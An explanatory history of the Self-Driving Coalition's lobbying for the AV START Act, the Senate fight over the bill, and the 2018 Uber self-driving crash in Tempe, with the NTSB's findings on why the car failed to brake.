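# The Self-Driving Coalition and the 2018 Uber Crash in Tempe

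## The coalition and its Senate bill before the crash, 2016 to March 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), running in self-driving mode, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the street, as Streetsblog USA reported in *Congress Can't Let Self-Driving Car Makers Treat People as Guinea Pigs* (2018). Uber was a founding member of the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, a lobbying group that promoted self-driving cars chiefly as a way to prevent road deaths. The group was then asking the US Senate to pass the AV START Act, a bill that would speed such cars onto the market.

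### Five rivals and a former regulator

Ford, Google, Lyft, Uber and Volvo Cars announced the coalition on 26 April 2016. They wanted "one clear set of federal standards", according to the founding statement quoted in Reuters' *These Major Players Are Uniting for Coalition on Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Google's car project later became Waymo, and the coalition has since renamed itself the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association.

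The founders competed with one another, Uber and Lyft most directly, but they shared a worry about rules. Companies such as Google and Lyft believed that inconsistent local laws would stall the rollout and hurt the business, as BuzzFeed News reported in *What Does The Autonomous Car Super-Lobby Want From U.S. Regulators?*. State proposals diverged in 2016, when a Michigan bill would have let cars run with nobody at the wheel, while California proposed to require a steering wheel and a licensed driver at all times.

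They also all wanted cars that would not need a person to take over. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades these systems by level. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver within certain limits, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. The coalition worked for Levels 4 and 5 because it reasoned that a design that hands control back to a person also brings back the person's mistakes. Test cars, however, commonly carried a vehicle operator, who sat in the driver's seat and had to watch the road and take over when the system failed.

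The founders hired David Strickland, a partner at the law firm Venable, as counsel and spokesperson. Strickland had run the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, from 2010 to 2014. *D.C. Lobbying Over Self-Driving Autos Revs Up*, a news story reposted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, quotes a letter in which the group's John Simpson called the "revolving door" between NHTSA and industry an embarrassment. Simpson counted four former agency officials, including Strickland, working to advance Google's cars, and asked the sitting administrator to promise not to lobby for self-driving car companies for seven years after leaving office. Simpson objected to a pattern of hiring, and the story gives no example of officials doing companies favors.

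NHTSA lets new vehicle technology go on sale without its approval, then studies it on the road, investigates defects and writes detailed standards later. "There is no pre-market regulation," Strickland told BuzzFeed News. He expected automated vehicles to be regulated the same way.

### The case to Congress, and an earlier death

On 27 June 2017 Strickland testified for the coalition before a House subcommittee that was considering a set of draft bills. He began with the 35,092 Americans killed and 2.44 million injured in crashes in 2015 (Strickland, 2017). He said driver error caused an estimated 94 percent of crashes, so fully self-driving cars were "very likely" to reduce fatal crashes by eliminating human error. He also promised mobility for disabled and elderly people, less congestion and higher productivity.

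Replacing human drivers lowers the death toll only if automated systems make fewer serious errors than people do, and Strickland gave the subcommittee no crash or test results from the members' cars to show this. The signs of progress he cited were a driverless ride by Google's project in Austin in October 2015, Lyft's goal of having self-driving cars provide half its rides by 2021, and Ford's plan to have a fully self-driving vehicle in commercial service the same year.

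The coalition wanted Congress to create one national framework and allow larger exemptions. States would keep control of registration, insurance, traffic enforcement and the rules of the road, but only the federal government would set standards for how a self-driving car is designed and performs. An exemption lets a company sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet every federal safety standard. Exemptions mattered to these companies because, as Strickland pointed out, some decades-old standards were written for cars with human drivers. One draft the coalition endorsed would have raised the annual limit from 2,500 vehicles to 100,000, and another would have lengthened exemptions from two years to five, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *SELF DRIVE Act to Face House Floor Vote*. Strickland accepted that exempted cars should have to offer equivalent safety.

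The coalition had already faced questions about a death involving Tesla, which was not a member. In the summer of 2016, Tesla disclosed that a driver had died in a Model S while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature. In *Major Self-Driving Car Lobbyist Talks Safety, Risk, and Tesla Autopilot* (Griffith, 2016), Strickland said the coalition's members were saddened but did not know all the details and had made no policy statement. He declined to fault Tesla while the investigation was open, but added that carmakers do not usually run public trials of technology that is not ready for sale.

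Two of Strickland's answers bear on the Tempe crash. He said the Model S "is not a self-driving car", because its driver had to keep watching the road. He also worried that "some player taking on unnecessary risk" might persuade the public that self-driving was dangerous and so spoil the chance to deploy it. He seems to have had smaller newcomers in mind, since he contrasted them with "large, well-capitalized" multinationals. The car in Tempe belonged to Uber, a founder of the coalition, and was a prototype of the self-driving cars the coalition was promoting.

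### What the AV START Act would have done

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver, according to the Los Angeles Times article *House passes bill to help self-driving cars hit the road sooner* (2017). The law firm Steptoe noted in its summary of the bill that vehicle and driver are hard to tell apart when a car has an automated driving system (ADS). In 2017 NHTSA had no standard for these systems, only guidance under which a developer could file a safety self-assessment, a voluntary report on its approach to safety.

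Federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter. For vehicles, this normally happens after NHTSA sets a standard for some aspect of a car's performance, and a state may then keep only an identical rule for that aspect. The version of the U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2017) that reached the floor calendar would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles (Levels 3 to 5, up to 10,000 pounds) in any of nine subject areas, even where no federal standard existed. These areas included system safety, crashworthiness, cybersecurity and vehicle behavior after a crash.

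The bill's ban on state rules would end for each subject once a federal standard on it took effect, but that standard would then displace state rules on the same subject. The bill did not require NHTSA to write performance standards for automated driving. A technical committee would have up to five years to recommend some, and the Secretary of Transportation would then have a year to decide whether to take up any.

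Exemptions would have grown in steps. The committee cut the sponsors' original figures sharply, at the urging of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

| Annual limit on exempted vehicles | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| AV START Act, as introduced | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| AV START Act, as amended in committee | 15,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
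| SELF DRIVE Act, as the House passed it | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

After four years a manufacturer could ask to exceed 80,000 vehicles. The Eno Center for Transportation, in *Senate Commerce Advances Automated Vehicle Bill, "AV START"* (2017), read the limits as applying to each manufacturer. The bill's wording is looser because it applies the limit to "the exemption", and a company with several models might have sought more than one.

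The third element was a mandatory safety evaluation report. A developer would file one when it began testing and again at least 90 days before any sale, then update it every year. A senior official would have to certify the contents, and the Secretary would publish them within 60 days, minus trade secrets. The report would have to cover, among other topics, how the system senses pedestrians and bicyclists crossing its path. But the U.S. Senate text barred the Secretary from making testing or sale conditional on a review of the report, and a company that was only testing could certify that some topics did not apply to it. For a program like Uber's, the bill would have made a voluntary report mandatory and let the company decide when its cars were fit for public roads. NHTSA would have kept its existing powers over defects.

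The House had passed its own bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, by voice vote on 6 September 2017. Its preemption clause, printed in the Congressional Record's *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), was broader than the Senate bill's. It covered any state rule on design, construction or performance that was not identical to a federal standard, as well as traffic and licensing laws that put an "unreasonable restriction" on the vehicles. In other respects the House bill was stricter. It capped each manufacturer's total exemptions, required NHTSA to begin a first rulemaking within 18 months, and barred most exemptions from crash-protection standards until a year after the agency had issued a reporting rule and a plan for new standards. Like the Senate bill, it did not let NHTSA delay deployment based on a company's safety paperwork.

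### Through committee, then stuck

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the AV START Act by voice vote on 4 October 2017, six days after its introduction. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the committee, wrote the bill with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. At the committee session, Blumenthal proposed an amendment requiring every highly automated vehicle to have a person behind the wheel and a manual override. Thune objected that this defeated the purpose of a driverless car. Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, also opposed the amendment, and Blumenthal withdrew it.

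In November Thune tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids days of floor debate. Any senator can block unanimous consent with a hold, a notice of objection, and several did. One was Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, who worried about the bill's effect on state laws that protect car dealers. The sponsors appear to have satisfied him by December, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017). Three Democrats continued to object, for different reasons.

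- Dianne Feinstein of California doubted the technology itself. "I do not want untested autonomous vehicles on the freeways," she told Bloomberg Government. Thune found her concerns the hardest to meet because they were the least specific.
- Blumenthal wanted safeguards for the moment when the technology fails, and warned of "another generation of cars that may be unsafe at any speed", a reference to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry.
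- Edward Markey of Massachusetts pressed for stronger rules on cyberattacks, privacy and the investigation of defects.

Thune was willing to negotiate with Blumenthal and Markey only up to a point. "They basically want a driver," he said in January 2018, in Roll Call's *Amid Safety Concerns, Senators Plan Path for Driverless Car Bill* (2018). He and Peters, the bill's sponsors, predicted at least 80 votes in a roll call. No vote ever tested that prediction, but easy passage in committee and in the House makes a majority plausible. Floor time was scarcer than votes, because tax reform, government funding and disaster relief came first.

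In February, with the bill delayed, Consumer Watchdog urged senators to block it unless it added enforceable standards and required a human driver able to take control. The group said California test data showed that most of the vehicles could not go more than a few hundred miles without human intervention. Industry supporters answered that the data reflected careful testing and that an intervention did not necessarily signal danger, as McKinnon (2018) reported in *Self-Driving Car Safety Legislation Stalls in The Senate*. Either interpretation could be right, because a count of interventions does not show how many prevented a crash.

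The coalition was also working in the states. On 12 February, five weeks before the crash, Strickland signed a memo to an Oregon legislative committee that was considering a task force on automated vehicles. The Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets (2018) wrote that it supported state efforts "to facilitate the rapid testing and deployment of fully autonomous vehicles". It asked Oregon to have the task force consider vehicles "with or without human operators", to drop the seat reserved for the cybersecurity industry, and to treat liability as a long-term question, arguing that existing tort law was good enough.

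### The letters of March 2018

On 5 March more than 100 companies and groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking them to bring the AV START Act to the floor before the Memorial Day recess at the end of May. The coalition signed the letter, and Ford, Lyft and Volvo also signed under their own names. Uber and Waymo do not appear separately in the list published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018). Most of the other signers were from outside the coalition, including nearly every major carmaker, Tesla, chip and telephone companies, the National Federation of the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. The signers wrote that the most important reason to hurry was "the potential lives that could be saved", and cited government data that human choice or error was a factor in about 94 percent of crashes. Strickland had made a stronger claim to the House, describing driver error as the cause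 rather than a factor.

A second letter went to the Senate leadership the same day from safety, public health, consumer, bicycling and pedestrian groups, under the name of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. They warned that putting private investment in unproven technology ahead of public safety could be dangerous. They asked for minimum performance standards for the computers that drive the cars, consumer education about what the cars can and cannot do, and attention to people with disabilities, according to *Stringent safety requirements needed before driverless cars hit the road* (2018), a summary by Consumer Action, which signed the letter.

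Nine days later the three senators with holds, joined by Tom Udall of New Mexico and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, set out terms on which they might let the bill through. Udall, Feinstein and colleagues (2018) wanted an end date on preemption, so that states would not lose their powers indefinitely while NHTSA wrote no rules. They asked that exemption limits apply to each company rather than each model. They also wanted safety reports for partly automated cars, and noted that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was examining its second crash in two years that might have involved a driver's overreliance on partial automation. The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. The senators wrote that self-driving cars should be no more likely to crash than existing cars and should protect pedestrians at least as well.

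Uber and Waymo then sent the Senate a joint letter, separate from the coalition's, urging it to pass the bill. They argued that the bill would "protect against a patchwork of regulations" that could only delay or complicate deployment, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Driverless-car makers want Congress to free them from state safety standards* (2018). *Tell Uber and Waymo*, a Consumer Reports petition against the two companies' lobbying, dates the letter to Friday 16 March, two days before the crash that killed Herzberg.

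## The industry's response and the end of the Senate bill, March to December 2018

The public first heard about the crash from the Tempe police. On Monday 19 March, they said that Herzberg was walking outside a crosswalk when the car hit her, and that the car was driving itself with a vehicle operator at the wheel (Maki and Sage, 2018, *Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Arizona Woman Crossing Street*). Sylvia Moir, the police chief, told the San Francisco Chronicle that footage from the car made it clear that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode". The Los Angeles Times brought the remark to a wider audience in *Uber victim stepped suddenly in front of self-driving car, police say* (2018). Moir also passed on the operator's account that Herzberg had appeared "like a flash". The Chronicle reported in its headline that an early probe showed no fault by Uber. Phoenix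 New Times later pointed out, in an article about Moir's critics, that the department's investigation had only just begun at the time.

The police account mattered well beyond Tempe. Beene and Levin (2018) explained that week in *Self-Driving Cars Keep Rolling Despite Uber Crash* that the industry could carry on much as before if Herzberg had stepped out too suddenly for any car to stop, but that a fault in the sensors or software might change the political debate.

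On 21 March the police released 22 seconds of video. Fortune (2018) noted that Herzberg appeared to be in the middle of the road already when the car struck her, and that the operator was looking down in the seconds before impact. Three experts told Daniels and Christie (2018), in *Uber Self-Driving Crash Calls Safety, Rules Into Question*, that the sensors should have spotted her and the car should have started braking. One of them, Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University, said she seemed to have been moving in the roadway for several seconds. Darkness does not readily explain the failure to detect her, because the car's lidar finds obstacles with its own laser light, though Rajkumar acknowledged that lidar can have a blind spot.

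Moir had excused both the human and the automated system, and the experts objected mainly to excusing the system. Daniel Sperling, who directed a transportation institute at the University of California, Davis, thought the system should have detected Herzberg but that it was "unlikely that a human driver would have done better" (Sage, Bellon and Carey, 2018, *Self-driving car industry confronts trust issues after Uber crash*).

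Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, also changed position. He had courted Uber and, earlier in March, had signed an order letting companies run cars with nobody on board. After the crash, he first warned against jumping to conclusions. By 27 March he was calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" and had suspended Uber's testing in the state, according to Automotive Fleet's *Arizona Halts Uber's Autonomous Testing* (2018).

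### What the coalition and its members said

In March 2018 the coalition's members commented on the death individually. Several searches for a statement by the coalition or Strickland from March to May 2018 have found none, though the group may have made one. The coalition took no position after the Tesla death in 2016, but Strickland told Griffith in an interview that everyone in the industry had expected such a death and that it was up to "my members and the industry" to win consumers over.

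Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the death "incredibly sad news" and said the company was thinking of the victim's family (The Washington Times, 2018). Uber took its test cars off the road in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. In April, Khosrowshahi told a transport forum that Uber still believed in the technology and that autonomous vehicles "at maturity will be safer" (Ratchet+Wrench, 2018). He would not say what had gone wrong or when tests might resume. His prediction also covered only mature vehicles, not whether Uber's prototypes had been safe enough for public streets.

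The car in the crash was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had adapted. A Volvo spokesman told Maki and Sage that the automated technology in it was not Volvo's.

Waymo distanced itself from Uber more sharply. On 24 March its chief executive, John Krafcik, spoke to a convention of car dealers in Las Vegas. He expressed respect for Herzberg and her family, then said of pedestrians and people with bicycles that "we have a lot of confidence that our technology would be robust", according to Transport Topics' *Waymo CEO Krafcik Has 'A Lot of Confidence'*. But he also called it a "very sad day" for Waymo because the car's technology was "representing the self-driving space", according to the Phoenix broadcaster KTAR.

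Those two remarks are hard to combine into a case for the whole industry. The coalition had told Congress that self-driving cars in general would save lives by removing human error. If a Waymo car would have stopped where an Uber car did not, the benefit depends on who built the car, and regulators need a way to tell good systems from bad ones before they are on public roads. The AV START Act's safety reports offered regulators little help with this because they could not delay a sale.

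Krafcik may well have been right about Waymo's cars. The New York Times had reported that Uber's cars could go only about 13 miles on average before a human had to intervene, and 12 News, a Phoenix television station, cited that figure when it looked into Waymo's claim. But a better average does not show what a Waymo car would have done on that road that night. Consumer Reports replied in its petition that neither company had proven its cars safe, and asked both to publish the data that would show whether they were.

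On 4 May, an oncoming car swerved across a median in Chandler, Arizona, and hit a Waymo minivan that a person was driving at the time. David Friedman, a former head of NHTSA, responded for Consumer Reports' advocacy division in Consumers Union's *Uber, Waymo Crashes Raise Safety, Transparency Concerns with Self-Driving Cars* (2018). He asked whether the automated system would have recognized the threat and how long the person had been in control. He wanted no tests on public roads until companies had proven their systems safe.

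Such proof was hard to get even for companies that wanted it. Amnon Shashua, the head of Intel's Mobileye unit, which makes vision systems for cars, told Sage and colleagues that the industry had to show its vehicles were far safer than human drivers. "Nobody talks about that because nobody knows what to do," he said.

### Other groups defend the technology

Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), a group that promotes self-driving cars as part of its campaign to reduce oil use, responded the day after the crash. Mark Rosenker, a former NTSB chairman who led SAFE's commission on automated vehicles, called the death a "terrible tragedy" and a reminder of the technology's "current limitations". In SAFE's *Fatal Self-Driving Vehicle Incident in Arizona Underscores Need for National Effort*, he compared it with the 6,000 pedestrians killed by human drivers the year before. The comparison is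 weak because people drove vastly more miles than Uber's cars, which had covered about 2 million in self-driving mode by the end of 2017.

The SAFE statement contained a standard that could be applied to Uber. In January 2017, Rosenker's commission had recommended that companies begin road tests only once they were confident that their vehicles were at least as safe as the average human driver. In assessing safety, companies could take into account backup drivers, speed restrictions and limits on where the cars went. But each company would decide for itself whether it was confident enough, so one that overrated its backup drivers could still meet the standard.

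The Coalition for Future Mobility, a separate organization representing auto, consumer and taxpayer groups, publicly supported the bill. Its spokesman, Scott Hall, told Daniels and Christie that the country needed a national framework to avoid a 50-state patchwork of laws. The Self-Driving Coalition made the same argument.

Most other developers kept testing on public roads, generally with backup drivers. They argued that delay would also lead to deaths, since about 40,000 Americans died in traffic each year. *Uber Crash Sparks Talk Of Tighter Rules For Self-Driving Cars* (Said, 2018) cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that widespread use of automated cars before they were perfect would save lives. But no company had shown that the prototypes then on the road were safer than human drivers. Stephen Beck, a management consultant, called this a catch-22,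 because the cars could not improve enough without driving in real traffic. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, which wanted a national moratorium, thought that testing in traffic made "human guinea pigs" of everyone else on the street.

### Senators divide over the lesson

Safety groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee on 19 March, for a hearing the next day on defective airbags. They asked the committee to delay the AV START Act until the NTSB had finished investigating the Tempe crash and a January crash in which a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in California. They also wanted NHTSA to require a "vision test" showing that a car could detect pedestrians, cyclists and other hazards. They wrote that exemption limits should rise every 24 months instead of every 12, and that states should keep their authority until federal rules existed.

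Thune thought the death was a reason to pass the bill, saying the same day that it "underscores the need to adopt laws and policies tailored for self-driving vehicles" (McKinnon, 2018, *Uber Driverless-Vehicle Accident Complicates Push to Ease Rules*). His argument had some merit. NZ Herald noted that Waymo and General Motors had filed voluntary safety self-assessments with the federal government and Uber had not. The bill would have required Uber to file a report, though not to stop testing.

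The senators who were already blocking the bill repeated their objections more forcefully. Markey wanted "robust safety, cybersecurity, and privacy rules in place" before self-driving vehicles went on the road, but promised to keep working on legislation (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2018). Feinstein said Congress had not yet carefully examined the vehicles' safety. At the airbag hearing, Blumenthal said the technology "has a long way to go before it is truly safe" and urged colleagues to learn from the airbag defects before taking up something more complex.

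People close to the bill disagreed about how much the death would matter. Shortly before the crash, Thune had predicted that the bill would get 85 votes on the floor, and a spokesman told NZ Herald that the prediction stood. A Senate aide complained in the same paper that opponents were using the death "as ammunition" and that anyone serious about the technology had known something like it would happen. McKinnon said the November elections could make Senate leaders less willing to take a risk on the floor. Former officials who spoke to Beene and Levin expected no significant new restrictions from an administration that disliked regulation.

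### The attempt to use the aviation bill

By May opponents feared that the sponsors would attach the AV START Act to a bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, which Congress could hardly refuse to pass. More than 40 signers asked congressional leaders to wait for the NTSB, which was by then investigating three crashes involving automated technology. Bigelow (2018), in *Safety Groups Ask Senate to Apply Brakes on Autonomous-Vehicle Bill*, also reported a worry that the bill could make later crashes harder to investigate, because it would have kept the Department of Transportation from writing rules on access to vehicle data until a new committee had made recommendations. The signers also argued that if industry executives thought widespread use was many years away, the Senate had time to deliberate.

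In July, Thune pursued attaching the AV START Act to the aviation bill. This would have helped a sponsor short of floor time because the act would not have needed its own vote, but opponents objected for the same reason. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, called the plan "a way to maneuver around transparency" in Bigelow (2018), *Safety Advocates Sound Alarm on Self-Driving-Vehicle Legislation*. A coalition of 65 consumer and street safety groups proposed nine changes to the AV START Act, including a vision test and the disclosure of crash data, according to Streetsblog USA's *Senators Want to Sneak Safety Exemptions for Self-Driving Cars Into Law*.

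Amitai Bin-Nun of SAFE defended the bill's slow timetable for standards. Bin-Nun told Bigelow that five years was a long time but that federal rules usually took longer, and that in the meantime the safety reports would put developers "on the record". Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and automation at Duke University, objected that the bill was based on the assumption that the technology was mature enough for the road, while researchers were still discovering how brittle the algorithms were.

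On 23 July, four months after the crash, the Self-Driving Coalition joined more than 100 companies and groups in another letter to the Senate's leaders supporting the bill. Ford and Volvo also signed separately. Lyft, which had signed under its own name in March, did not this time, nor did Uber or Waymo. The signers again gave the lives that could be saved as the most important reason to pass the bill and cited the 94 percent figure, but did not mention Herzberg's death.

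The aviation plan failed. Industry groups tried again in early September, a year after the House vote, by appealing to the Senate (Ratchet+Wrench, 2018). By then the sponsors' best remaining chance was the short session after the November elections.

### The December draft

For that session, Thune and Peters offered a revised bill, and Peters lobbied fellow Democrats in person. The Los Angeles Times described the concessions listed in a memo circulating among Republicans. Many of them addressed requests that the five Democratic senators had made on 14 March, before the crash.

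| What the five senators asked for in March | What the sponsors offered in December |
|---|---|
| An end date on preemption | Nothing that Markey accepted as a "meaningful sunset" |
| Exempted cars as safe as existing ones | The same overall safety, occupant protection and crash avoidance as other cars |
| No interference with state traffic laws | Clearer state and local authority over how vehicles operate |
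| Safety reports for partly automated cars | Crash reports for these cars, and public education about their limits |
| Cybersecurity and privacy safeguards | A role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology in considering these concerns |

The sponsors also agreed to require automated cars to "identify, detect and respond" to pedestrians and bicyclists, a concession that the newspaper connected to Herzberg's death. The earlier text had only required companies to describe how their systems sensed pedestrians and bicyclists.

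Despite the offer, Markey refused to support a bill without a firm end date on preemption, which would give Congress a reason to revisit the subject and NHTSA a reason to write rules. Blumenthal acknowledged progress but said both chambers needed more time to review the draft. Opponents also objected that NHTSA could not order recalls based on the companies' safety reports, and that companies could keep vital information from the public by calling it a trade secret.

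Consumer organizations had complained since at least 2 March about forced arbitration, in which a contract sends a customer's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Their letter to Thune and Nelson was titled *Lack of consumer protection in AV START from forced arbitration clauses* (2018). The December draft preserved claims under state law, and the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, at first supported that change. It turned against the draft after reading the rest.

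The sponsors hoped to attach the new version to a year-end spending bill. Safety and consumer groups opposed this, as they had opposed the aviation plan. Their joint statement, published by Consumer Reports as *Flawed Driverless Car Bill Would Endanger Road Users*, cited the crashes still under NTSB investigation. The Senate passed its spending measure without the AV START Act, and the measure then stalled over President Trump's border wall. In the week of 21 December Thune confirmed that the act was dead for that Congress and called the outcome "disappointing", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018). He still thought it might pass with a funding bill early in the new year. Hilary Cain of Toyota called the failure "a missed opportunity". The act's opponents promised in Consumer Reports' *Defective Driverless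 Car Legislation Fails to Advance* (2018) to work for a better bill in 2019.

### Why the bill failed

Many people blame the crash for the bill's failure. Christian Britschgi made a version of this argument in Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan*, writing that the crash made cautious senators warier and amplified critics' safety concerns. Opposition grew from the 27 public interest groups that Automotive Fleet's *Groups Pressure Senate Leaders to Halt Autonomous Car Bill* (2018) counted on 8 March to the 65 that Streetsblog USA counted in July. Bigelow also found that Senate support had slipped from near unanimity.

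The bill's decisive opponents had objected before the crash. The five senators whom Reason credited with keeping the bill off the floor had all signed the letter of 14 March, four days before Herzberg died, and three of them had been objecting since 2017. Neither Britschgi nor Bigelow named a senator who switched from support to opposition because of Tempe. Estimates of the bill's support barely changed, from at least 80 votes in January to 85 in March and 80 to 85 in July. Before and after the crash, the sponsors had neither unanimous consent nor floor time. In December Markey was still holding out for an end date on preemption, which the senators had requested in the March letter.

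The crash probably hurt the Senate bill by delaying it. It let opponents make the moderate-sounding request that the Senate wait for the investigators, and it made quietly attaching the measure to the aviation bill harder to defend. The sponsors might have failed to satisfy Markey and Blumenthal anyway, but they had only until the end of 2018 to try, and the NTSB did not finish its investigation of the Tempe crash until November 2019.

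## What federal investigators found, May 2018 to March 2020

The NTSB released its first findings on 24 May 2018, while the AV START Act was still before the Senate. According to its *Preliminary Report*, Uber's system registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed emergency braking. Uber told investigators that it disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behavior, and relied on the vehicle operator to step in. The NTSB later refined this account, finding that the system could brake hard in some emergencies and that it did sound an alert in Tempe, but too late to help.

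These findings undercut the Tempe police chief's early remark that the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a human or the automated system was driving. They also gave critics of the AV START Act new evidence. William Wallace of Consumers Union (2018) called Uber's system "far too dangerous to be tested off a closed track" and said the bill would only make the danger worse.

The operator told investigators that neither of the two phones in the car was in use before the crash, and that the system's display had been the distraction. The NTSB rejected that account in its final report, adopted on 19 November 2019, and explained in detail why the car had not braked.

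### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was traveling at 44 mph in the right lane of North Mill Avenue, where the limit was 45. Herzberg was walking the bicycle across the road from the median on the left.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber's system predicted the paths of objects. Radar, lidar and cameras detected an object, and the software labeled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label usually came with a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software predicted a path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and started again. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

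The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to show how this affected Herzberg's predicted path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Standing still, or along the left lane |
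| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time. A continuous record of her positions would have shown this, but the software discarded its record each time it changed how it classified her. Even when a classification lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic.

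The software never labeled her a pedestrian, and even the right label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a mid-block crossing only from the movements of someone it kept labeling as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and it trained them on a closed course with motorized dummies.

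### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer to the right of what it had labeled a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that the object, now labeled a bicycle, would be fully in its lane, and steering around it was no longer possible.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. An emergency triggered "action suppression", a one-second period in which the system held back its braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not warn the operator when this period began.

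If the danger remained after that second, the system would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car struck her at 39 mph.

The car would have needed about 41 meters to stop from 44 mph, and Herzberg was 350 feet, or about 107 meters, ahead when radar first detected her. The stopping distance is the writer's calculation, not the NTSB's, and assumes braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ to 7 m/s². At 44 mph a car covers 19.7 meters each second. In the 1.4 seconds the braking takes to reach 7 m/s², the car travels about 25 meters and slows to 14.8 meters per second. It then needs 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16 meters, to stop.

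The car could have stopped within Uber's braking limits if it had begun braking a little more than two seconds before the impact. If it had begun the same braking at 1.2 seconds, it would still have been moving at more than 30 mph when it reached the pedestrian. Action suppression and the rule against softening a crash made the impact harder, but the failure to predict her path did more to cause it.

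### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated driving system was in control. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands.

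Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying how fast and at what angle Herzberg walked. City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed in its model that the sensors worked perfectly. City Safety's pedestrian function was designed only for speeds up to 43 mph. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo, which had co-founded the coalition with Uber, was already selling cars with a feature that would probably have prevented the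 crash or made it less severe.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it.

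The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly up the street and could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The street was considerably brighter than it looked in the video the police had released.

The NTSB attributed the distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Complacency probably does not fully explain the distraction, since the operator put the phone in place before leaving the garage, against company rules. But research in aviation, shipping and industry has found the same tendency in many people, and Uber did little to counter it.

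The coalition favored Levels 4 and 5 partly because it considered people unreliable as a backup, and the NTSB's findings support that view. The findings also apply to any test car that depends on a person behind the wheel, as most developers' test cars did.

Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. This let the company run more cars, but it also removed a colleague who could help watch the road and who might have objected to the operator watching the television show.

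A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they checked, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found violations. Before the crash, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe car.

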